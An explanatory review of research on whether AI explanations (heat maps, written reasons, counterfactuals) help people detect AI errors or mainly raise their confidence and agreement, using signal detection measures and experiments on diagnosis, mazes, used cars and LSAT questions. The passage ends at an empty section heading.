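# AI explanations that raise confidence and agreement without improving error detection

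## Agreement with an AI and detection of its errors

Many AI systems advise a person who then makes the decision, such as a doctor reading an X-ray, a bank officer reviewing a loan application or a buyer looking at a used car. An *AI recommendation* is the answer, label or advice the system gives. An *explanation* is anything presented with the recommendation to show why the system gave it. Designers and regulators hope that explanations will help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, and researchers have tested this in many experiments. Explanations often make people more confident and more willing to agree with the AI, even when it is wrong, but in some experiments people given explanations caught more of its errors.

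Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants made diagnoses with help from an AI model. In one case, clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia was the cause of a patient's respiratory failure. The patient did not have pneumonia, but the model, which the team had deliberately biased, rated it as likely. A heat map over the chest X-ray marked the parts of the image that most influenced the model, and it highlighted the bones rather than the lungs. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces such an image. Low bone density is a sign of age, not of pneumonia, so the heat map gave clinicians a visible reason to reject the recommendation. Some still diagnosed pneumonia.

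Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Reasonably accurate AI predictions raised that figure by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with heat maps. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when shown with heat maps that openly marked irrelevant parts of the image, but the difference between those two losses could be due to chance. If the team had tested only the accurate model, the heat maps would have looked modestly successful. An explanation's performance when the AI is right reveals little about its performance when the AI is wrong, and several common ways of scoring these experiments mix the two.

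### What users see as an explanation

Heat maps are a type of feature highlight, which marks or ranks the parts of the input that most affected the output, such as words in a hotel review, a patient's age or a patch of an image. A heat map can be made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the output changes. Feature highlights are by far the most common type of explanation in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 58 studies that used feature importance, compared with 14 that used examples, 10 that used rules and 8 that used counterfactuals.

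An explanation by similar cases compares the new case with earlier ones whose outcomes people already know. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have produced a different result. In an example from *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025), an applicant would have got the loan with an income of $50,000 instead of $45,000. Written reasons, which *MetaExplainer* (2025) lists as "rationale" explanations, explain a result in sentences that a lay reader can follow. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write such reasons fluently on any subject. Some also display their reasoning, the text they generate before answering. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw text and show users what appears to be a summary, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM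 Explanations*.

A *post-hoc explanation* is one that a system produces after a recommendation has been made, and it need not describe how the recommendation came about. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, for example, DeepSeek R1 answered exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A different model, DeepSeek V3, which had no part in reaching those answers, wrote the arguments for them. These arguments may still be useful, since a reader can check an argument regardless of where it came from, but they don't record how R1 found its answers. Displayed reasoning looks much more like such a record, though it is not always a faithful one.

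### The four outcomes

A user can accept or reject a recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| **User rejects** | Under-reliance | Error detection |

*Acceptance* covers the whole top row, and *overreliance* covers only its right-hand half. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) also uses *overreliance* to mean accepting an AI's decision even when it is wrong.

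People can also make mistakes by rejecting an AI's advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether an asking price was reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and in about two thirds of those rejections the advice was correct.

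The table needs careful reading because rejecting a wrong recommendation guarantees the right answer only when a question has two possible answers. When there are more, the user must also find the correct one, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts an error as recovered only if they do. Acceptance is also ambiguous, because a person may have reached the same answer alone. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates acceptance rates only from cases in which the person's own answer differed from the AI's, or would probably have differed.

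### What trust, confidence, agreement and accuracy leave out

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. The two can differ, as when someone distrusts a system but has to use it. People may also accept wrong advice by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the outcome, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

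When trust predicts behaviour, it predicts agreement with the AI. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust ratings correlated with following the AI at r = 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation between participants. That correlation includes agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Ratings of the explanation itself are no more reliable. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which perceived explainability was closely associated with trust but only modestly with accuracy.

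An explanation can raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which one infers the missing panel of a pattern, and revealed the AI's help in stages. Participants got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either written reasons or a heat map. Their confidence at these stages was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 on a five-point scale, so it rose only after the explanation, which did not improve accuracy. The sample is small and so is the rise in confidence, but a designer who measured only confidence would have credited the explanation with a benefit that came from the AI's answer.

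Agreement includes both correct acceptance and overreliance, so the same rise in agreement can come from people accepting more right answers or more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues asked people to judge AI answers to problems that most participants could not solve, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw the answer alone and 64.5% when they also saw the model's full reasoning. All of that rise came from right answers, whose acceptance went from 60.4% to 75.0%. Acceptance of wrong answers stayed at about 54%, which the researchers stress is worryingly high. The figures are rough because each condition had only 25 people.

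Overall accuracy can rise even when people catch no more of an AI's errors. If the AI is usually right, people can make more correct decisions simply by accepting more of its recommendations, and something close to this happened in the used-car experiment. Adding a written explanation to the AI's verdict raised correct decisions from 61.8% to 63.9%. Participants accepted 71.9% of the right advice, up from 67.8%, and caught 40.0% of the errors, down from 43.8%, though the drop in errors caught could easily be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people agreed with the AI more but were no better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. A participant who accepted every recommendation without looking at a car would have scored 75%, higher than the average in any of the experiment's conditions, while catching no errors.

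### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as deciding whether a faint stimulus was present, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight of AI depends on reliable error detection and propose the theory as a way to study it. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice as follows. Let H be the share of right recommendations that a user accepts, and F the share of wrong recommendations that the same user accepts. Then:

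d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d′, is *discrimination*. It is zero for a user who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The second, c, measures the user's willingness to accept advice regardless of its quality, and is negative when the user leans towards accepting and positive when the user leans towards rejecting. Both formulas assume that the user's impressions of right recommendations vary as widely as their impressions of wrong ones.

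In an invented example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, users accept 70% of its correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, these rates rise to 85% and 60%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 80 | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Errors caught, of 20 | 12 | 8 |
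| Correct judgements, of 100 | 68 | 76 |
| Share of accepted recommendations that are wrong | 12.5% | 15% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Willingness to accept, c | −0.14 | −0.64 |

The explanations do not change discrimination. Shown one right and one wrong recommendation side by side, these users would pick the right one about 71% of the time, with or without explanations. Only c changes, and this accounts for the eight extra correct judgements, because users accept twelve more right recommendations and four more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the users are worse off with the explanations.

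The effect of explanations also depends on how often the AI is right. If the acceptance rates stay the same but the AI is right only half the time, explanations lower the number of correct judgements from 65 in 100 to 62.5. They break even when the AI is right in about 57% of cases. Above that, an experimenter who looks only at the accuracy of users' judgements will report that the explanations work. The AI's accuracy also affects what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong. For a user who accepts everything, false trust is 20% when the AI is right 80% of the time and 50% when it is right half the time.

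The acceptance rates in the used-car experiment give a d′ of about 0.31 without the written explanation and 0.33 with it, while c falls from −0.31 to −0.42. This is a milder form of the invented pattern, with weaker discrimination in both conditions. In the exam-problem experiment, the full reasoning text raised d′ from about 0.16 to 0.57 because participants got better at recognising right answers, but they caught the same 46% of errors in both conditions. Discrimination can therefore change without error detection changing, and readers need both H and F to tell which has changed. Some studies don't report these rates. Raees and Papangelis had to exclude several that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switches of decision, which left 22 papers, 20 of which tested novices.

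The largest reanalysis, by Berger and colleagues, covered 16 conditions with explanations, in four datasets with about 50,000 decisions, and found no clear pattern in d′ or c. In their ten datasets of advice without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. People who already had an answer were, if anything, too reluctant to change it, so in such a setting an explanation that only raised acceptance could do some good.

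### Knowledge and oversight

Low discrimination is a practical problem, and it may also bear on blame. Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they had some control over it and met a *knowledge condition*, meaning they knew, believed or were in a position to know enough about what they were doing. This condition matters for human oversight of AI because an overseer's job is to notice when something is wrong. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", self-control and fitting intentions, and that the first three together suffice for moral responsibility. The clinician with the X-ray has the power to overrule the AI, but it is less certain that they have the knowledge.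 Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as summarized by Langer, Lazar and Baum, overseers are expected to interpret outputs correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to overtrust them, and override them when necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) links what overseers must know to monitoring, which it treats as a signal detection task where the overseer has to notice the relevant cues and tell them apart. An explanation can make all of these requirements harder to meet if it gives the overseer a sense of understanding but leaves d′, and so their ability to find the error, unchanged.

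### Three views of what explanations do

One view is that explanations help people check an AI. An explanation gives the user something to compare with the case, such as a marked route through a maze that visibly crosses a wall, and users get better at telling right advice from wrong when this comparison takes less effort than solving the problem. On this view, explanations fail when they are too hard to check or users have no reason to check them. A rival view is that explanations mainly persuade. A reason makes a recommendation look better founded whether or not it is, so users accept more of both right and wrong advice. A third view is that explanations have no fixed effect, and that the outcome depends on the interface's design and purpose. The designer may or may not have intended the harm.

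The sharpest disagreement concerns wrong recommendations. If explanations work by helping people check the AI, agreement with wrong recommendations (F) should fall wherever the explanation exposes a flaw. If they work by persuasion, F should rise along with agreement with right recommendations (H), and a *placebic explanation*, which is worded as a reason but contains no information, should do almost as well as a real one. The third view predicts that either result can occur, depending on features of the design. Written reasons from language models are a hard case for all three views because they can read equally well for right and wrong answers, yet Cohen and colleagues found that on logic questions from the American law school admission test, such reasons raised both agreement with right answers and recovery from wrong ones. Proponents of the three views also disagree about how far to believe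 people who say they understand, given the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to think one can explain how something works in more detail than one can. Those who think explanations work through checking want them to be easier to verify and want users who know the subject. Those who suspect persuasion want users to commit to their own answer first, or to hear the case against the AI's answer. Those who put design first consider no such repair safe until they know who built the interface and what the builders stood to gain from acceptance.

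## The view that explanations help people check an AI

The first argument for this view is that people can compare a reason with the facts, whereas a bare answer gives them nothing to examine. For example, if an AI recommends an exit from a maze without showing the route, a person has to solve the maze, trust the answer or ignore it. Seeing the route lets them check it against the walls. People ask one another for reasons when a lot is at stake, and Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, suspects that they would not go to so much trouble if it did not help them decide whom to agree with.

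### Why an accurate AI may not be enough

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently accurate AI needs no explanation. Alex London, whose argument Buijsman discusses, points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. London argues that patients may suffer if a hospital chooses an explainable system over a more accurate one.

Buijsman accepts that better outcomes are what matter, but replies that an accurate AI does not necessarily make its users accurate. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less than the 55.5% for people without advice, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate AI put in less effort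 and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

Neither result shows that explanations would have helped. Buijsman admits that feature highlights and counterfactuals have done little for people's performance in experiments, but he argues that they have also done little to help people predict what the system will do next, so these experiments don't show what a real gain in understanding would achieve. That may be right, but if an explanation that fails to help is always counted as not a real explanation, no experiment could refute the view. For a fair test, researchers have to decide in advance which explanations should help.

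Buijsman also argues that explanations help after a mistake has been made. Rejected applicants can't dispute the reasoning behind a decision without knowing it, and developers can fix an error more precisely if they know its cause. So explanations can be worth having even if nobody catches the error at the time. But he concedes that the argument from outcomes gives no grounds for rejecting an opaque system that still leads to better decisions overall.

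EU lawmakers wrote a similar hope into the AI Act. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 adds the human oversight duties described in the previous section. Neither article prescribes a type of explanation or a share of errors that overseers must catch. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

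### Checking has to cost less than solving

In a more refined version of the view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer easy enough to be worth doing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. People can accept the AI's answer, check it or do the task themselves, and they lean towards whichever option seems to give the most benefit for the effort.

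The researchers put this in words, but a simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let B be the value of a right answer, e the chance that the AI is wrong, t the cost of solving the task and k the cost of checking the AI's answer. Assume that the check never fails, and that anyone who finds an error then solves the task. The expected returns are:

Accept without checking: (1 − e)B

Solve alone: B − t

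Check first: B − k − et

Checking is the best choice only if k is smaller than both e(B − t) and (1 − e)t. In the invented examples below, a right answer is worth 10 points and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, except where the table gives another figure. Solving a hard maze subtracts 3 points, and solving an easy one subtracts 0.5. Checking subtracts 0.5 points with a highlighted route and 2.5 with written directions.

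| | Accept | Solve alone | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, highlighted route | 8 | 7 | **8.9** |
| Hard maze, written directions | **8** | 7 | 6.9 |
| Easy maze, highlighted route | 8 | **9.5** | 9.4 |
| Hard maze, highlighted route, AI wrong 2% of the time | **9.8** | 7 | 9.4 |
| Hard maze, written directions, right answer worth 30 | 24 | **27** | 26.9 |

Checking the explanation is the best option only in the first row. In the easy maze, people may as well solve the maze themselves, and with written directions they either trust the AI or, if the reward is high enough, solve the maze. The fourth row is a problem for anyone who hopes that explanations will support oversight of very reliable systems. The explanation is as easy to check as in the first row, but errors are so rare that looking for them is no longer worth the effort, and all of them get through. The recruiters who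 made less effort with the better AI may have reasoned this way.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants picked one of four exits to a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was normally right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people in a pilot solved alone. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The first study showed 340 participants easy, medium or hard mazes (10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares), with either the AI's answer alone or that answer with the AI's route highlighted. People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, although the team had predicted that it would help in medium ones. In hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

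The team then gave another 170 people the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people with highlights in both medium and hard mazes, and did no better or worse than people who had seen no explanation. This counts against the idea that explanations mainly persuade, because a long list of directions looks like a reason and should have made the wrong exits more convincing.

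In a small follow-up, the highlighted route either stopped at the first wall it hit or turned blue beyond it. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject advice once they know it is wrong, but the blue line marked the error for them. An AI that could tell when its route crossed a wall could have looked for another route instead.

The fourth study varied the reward, paying 114 people either one cent or fifty cents for each correct answer in hard mazes. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate, and the highlights again reduced overreliance. In the last study, 76 people repeatedly chose between a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation, for a smaller payment that rose or fell depending on their choices. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes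 than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. People evidently valued explanations that saved them work, even in medium mazes, where highlights had not clearly reduced overreliance.

These studies are the best evidence for the checking view, because the team varied how much effort checking took and registered its predictions in advance for four of the five studies. The explanations reduced overreliance without cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they accept advice. But the explanations were more dependable than those few real systems offer. The route shown was always possible when the answer was right and impossible when it was wrong, so anyone who checked it carefully knew whether to accept the answer. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few methods that make checking much less work than doing the task by hand,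 and suggested that "maybe we need to build some."

### What most explanations leave unchecked

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that so many experiments have disappointing results because few explanations let people verify the AI's recommendations. In their view, an explanation contributes to complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, only to the extent that it makes this verification possible. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, but someone can know which words or pixels influenced a model without knowing whether it was right.

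They compare the maze to a well-known type of problem in computer science. Deciding whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match probably takes a search that grows exponentially with its size. But anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once. If an AI searches and a person checks, the person has to work hard only on the cases where the AI has failed. The two can then outperform either one alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

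Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair outperformed both. In the other three, the pair outperformed both without a verifiable explanation, but people also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. All 29 results fit Fok and Weld's view, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. Complementary performance, in which the pair outperforms both, is also a demanding standard, since an explanation could help people catch more errors and still leave them less accurate than the AI.

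On this view, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings, which is a common worry about post-hoc explanations. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that black-box models lack the recognisable beliefs and concerns that having reasons requires, and that presenting the output of explanation methods as reasons may lead users to rely on it too much. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A person checking an AI's route through a maze needs only normative reasons, because how the AI found it makes no difference as long as the route is open.

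The chest X-rays in the previous section fit this account. A heat map over the bones showed clinicians that the model had relied on the wrong part of the image, but its diagnosis could still be right. They had to read the X-ray themselves to find out whether the patient had pneumonia.

A clearer test comes from Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to guess someone's profession from a short biography, choosing from teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. An AI gave its own guess, and about half the participants also saw which words had most influenced it. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. The researchers measured how difficult each one was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI's help:

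d = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The value of d is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. Across the biographies, d ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people chose the most popular answer, to 0.66, where only 47% did.

On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong guesses than people without them. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones highlights may have led people to accept more wrong guesses. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was statistically significant for acceptance (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). Even on the easy biographies, people with highlights agreed with the wrong guess more often than people who had no AI advice.

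The two teams meant different things by "hard", so this result doesn't contradict the maze results, where explanations helped only with the hardest tasks. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but a marked route is quick to check because everyone knows that it must not cross a wall. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but its text fits several professions. Highlighting the word "patients" doesn't help someone who cannot tell whether it points to a surgeon or a psychologist. This ambiguity makes an answer harder to check as well as harder to find. Zhang and colleagues suggest using highlights for easy, high-volume work such as clear cases in content moderation. They think difficult fields such as medical diagnosis may need other kinds of help.

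### Written reasons for logic questions

The strongest recent support for the view comes from Cohen and colleagues' experiment, which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty science and engineering students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten difficult multiple-choice questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
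|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Reasons written by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Reasons written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Agreement and recovery both rose when people saw the language model's reasons, and only this group beat the AI's own score of 60%. If explanations only made people more willing to agree, recovery should have fallen as agreement rose. The result also challenges Fok and Weld, who had classed written reasons for logic questions as unverifiable, based on an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The expert reasons in the table come from that experiment and helped much less than the model's reasons, so whether people can check an answer seems to depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task.

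But to recover from a wrong answer, a student must both reject it and find the correct option. Suppose half the students in each group rejected the wrong answers. If 55% of those students then found the correct option without explanations, and 95% did with explanations, recovery would rise from 27.5% to 47.5% with no change in error detection. These rejection figures are invented, but the published rates cannot rule them out. d′ cannot be calculated from the published rates either, because it requires the share of wrong answers that students accepted.

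This possibility is realistic because the researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on every option, including the ones it did not recommend. Such comments would have helped students who read them to choose a different answer as well as to judge the AI's. Help with choosing an answer would still be a benefit, but a different one from noticing that a recommendation is wrong.

The improvement also rests on small numbers. Each group made 80 decisions about wrong advice, so the difference is 38 recoveries instead of 22. The paper reports an identical test result for recovery and for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Its pairwise comparisons are for accuracy rather than recovery. Even in the best group, students failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

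The same team found no such benefit with RAVEN matrices, the visual puzzles described in the previous section. In a larger experiment with 100 students, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. No kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly over the AI's answer alone. Students who read the language model's reasons agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. In the smaller experiment, students saw the answer first and the explanation afterwards. Their accuracy on puzzles the AI got wrong was 33.67% both before and after the explanation.

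One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that LSAT questions and the reasons given for their answers are both in words, while a student reading about a RAVEN puzzle has to translate sentences back into shapes. That would be the same obstacle that made written directions useless in the mazes. This is plausible, but the puzzle reasons came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse. The experiments changed the task, the model and the explanations together, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference.

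### Checking the evidence instead

If people need to compare an AI's explanation with the facts, it may be better to show them the facts directly. *Show me the evidence* reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people saw an AI's verdict on eight claims and its level of certainty. Some participants also saw reasons for the verdict, some saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could click to open the two documents the AI had used.

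Participants overwhelmingly called the documents the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had seen an explanation. They also found explanations helpful, especially when the AI was right or highly confident. But participants who had explanations used the documents less, and turned to them mainly when an explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents.

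This supports the idea that people want to inspect something, but it is a problem for the checking view. An explanation is supposed to help people compare a recommendation with the facts, and here it partly replaced that comparison. This does little harm if bad explanations look bad, because people then go back to the documents, but a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict doesn't prompt them to do so. The experiment can't show how much the documents improved error detection, because every participant had access to them.

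In early trials, the researchers asked people to judge whether each claim was true, but people often read the documents and ignored the AI. To keep the AI relevant, the researchers changed the question to whether to use its prediction or do more research, and added a five-minute limit. When people had enough time and the documents were short, checking the evidence was the same as doing the task. An explanation could save work only when there was too much evidence to read.

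### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

The view is therefore most accurate for tasks where finding an answer takes a lot of work and checking it takes little. Fok and Weld give the example of a factual question that an AI answers with a passage from a trusted source, since finding the passage may take hours but reading it takes seconds. A hospital rota is similar, because anyone can confirm that no nurse has two shifts at once, even if writing the rota took all day.

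Readers can only partly check many of these tasks. If the AI quotes a clause, the reader can confirm that the contract contains it, but if the AI reports that there is no such clause, the reader has to read the whole contract to be sure. Fok and Weld note the same asymmetry in mazes, where a blocked route does not prove that no open route exists. This matters in medicine, because when an AI misses a tumour, it leaves no mark on the scan for a doctor to check. A reader can also see that the rota breaks no rules, but not that it is the best one available.

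Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that explanations have no ethical value, whether or not the AI's output can be checked independently. If a biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, the doctor doesn't need to know why the AI classified it as cancerous. If an AI picks the best candidate for a job, no one can independently confirm the choice, and a post-hoc explanation just adds a second opaque process to the first. Robbins concludes that in both cases the explanation gives people no more control over the decision.

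But a check is not much use to someone who lacks the time to carry it out. In the maze studies, participants could always have checked the AI's answer by solving the maze, but in hard mazes many didn't until a highlighted route made checking easy. A biopsy would also catch only some of the AI's errors, because doctors are unlikely to order one for a mole that the AI has called harmless.

Robbins's argument is harder to answer for hiring, lending and predictions of crime. Reasonable employers disagree about what makes a good candidate, and a bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid. An explanation may still expose an obvious fault, such as a decision that depended on race, but Robbins points out that a model can pick up the same information from unrecognised combinations of other features. The AI Act lists hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses, so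 it requires effective oversight in some of the areas where an explanation is least likely to let an overseer verify the answer.

Buijsman proposes using the AI differently in such cases, so that people no longer have to check its recommendations. One system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, but does not say whether the patient has sepsis. Clinicians then make the diagnosis from test results they already know how to interpret. In another of his examples, an insurer lets an AI approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing AI advice. Anyone whose claim is rejected can then get an explanation from the person who made the decision.

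## The view that explanations mainly persuade

On the persuasion view, people find explanations convincing without checking them, because they take a clear, detailed reason as a sign that the answer is right. This habit makes sense between people, since someone who has only guessed tends to hesitate or stay vague when asked why, so a fluent answer is some evidence of knowledge. But a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A reader who relies on fluency then becomes more confident in both and no better at telling them apart. Even careful readers may rely on it when they lack the time or knowledge to check an explanation, because fluency is easy to judge.

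In the smaller puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. This result fits the persuasion view but is hard for the checking view to explain, because people who were checking the AI's answers should have lost confidence in at least some of the wrong ones.

### Reasons without information

The idea began with an experiment at a university in New York, described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). (Ellen Langer, a psychologist, is not the Langer who wrote about human oversight of AI.) A researcher approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, and some also heard a real reason, that the researcher was in a rush. The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. Langer called such information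 placebic. The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the researcher had more.

| Share who let the researcher go first | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The result in the top row made the experiment famous. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) found 1,514 citations of the experiment, many of them uncritical. But the groups were small. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed when given the empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 given no reason. If the empty reason had made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 8% of the time. A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that people's willingness to comply depended on the kind of reason they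 heard, which suggests that they were listening to it.

The bottom row, where the favour was large, matters more for AI advice. There, the empty reason did not increase compliance. Ellen Langer and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people follow habit when a request takes little effort and pay attention when it takes more. It is unclear which row applies to a doctor using an AI. Accepting a wrong diagnosis can do great harm but takes only a click, and the experiment varied the effort of complying, not the harm of a mistake.

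Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations in a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third group saw explanations of how the app used calories and personal details, and how certain its recommendations were.

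| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they understood the app after empty explanations than after real ones, but a difference of two people means little with ten in a group. It is also unclear whether choosing salad was a mistake, because the scenario allowed it if avoiding it would affect the diet too much. The placebic explanation of the meals was not quite empty, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

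The most useful contribution of Eiband and colleagues' study is its recommendation that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with no explanation. If real and placebic explanations do equally well, the content of the real ones has added nothing. Most of the experiments in the previous sections had no placebic condition, so part of any benefit or harm they found may come from the mere presence of a reason.

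### Early results with AI advice

The best-known support for this view from AI research is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021). People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered LSAT questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

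Schemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of earlier experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people who worked alone, but not people who had the advice without explanations.

Neither result establishes that explanations mainly persuade, although by then that seemed the natural reading of the evidence. An average over many experiments can hide gains in some and losses in others. Bansal's team found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when given explanations, but Fok and Weld would reply that people could not have used those explanations to check the answers. Supporting the persuasion view further required specifying how much an explanation should change a person's belief and how much it does.

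### A model of persuasion

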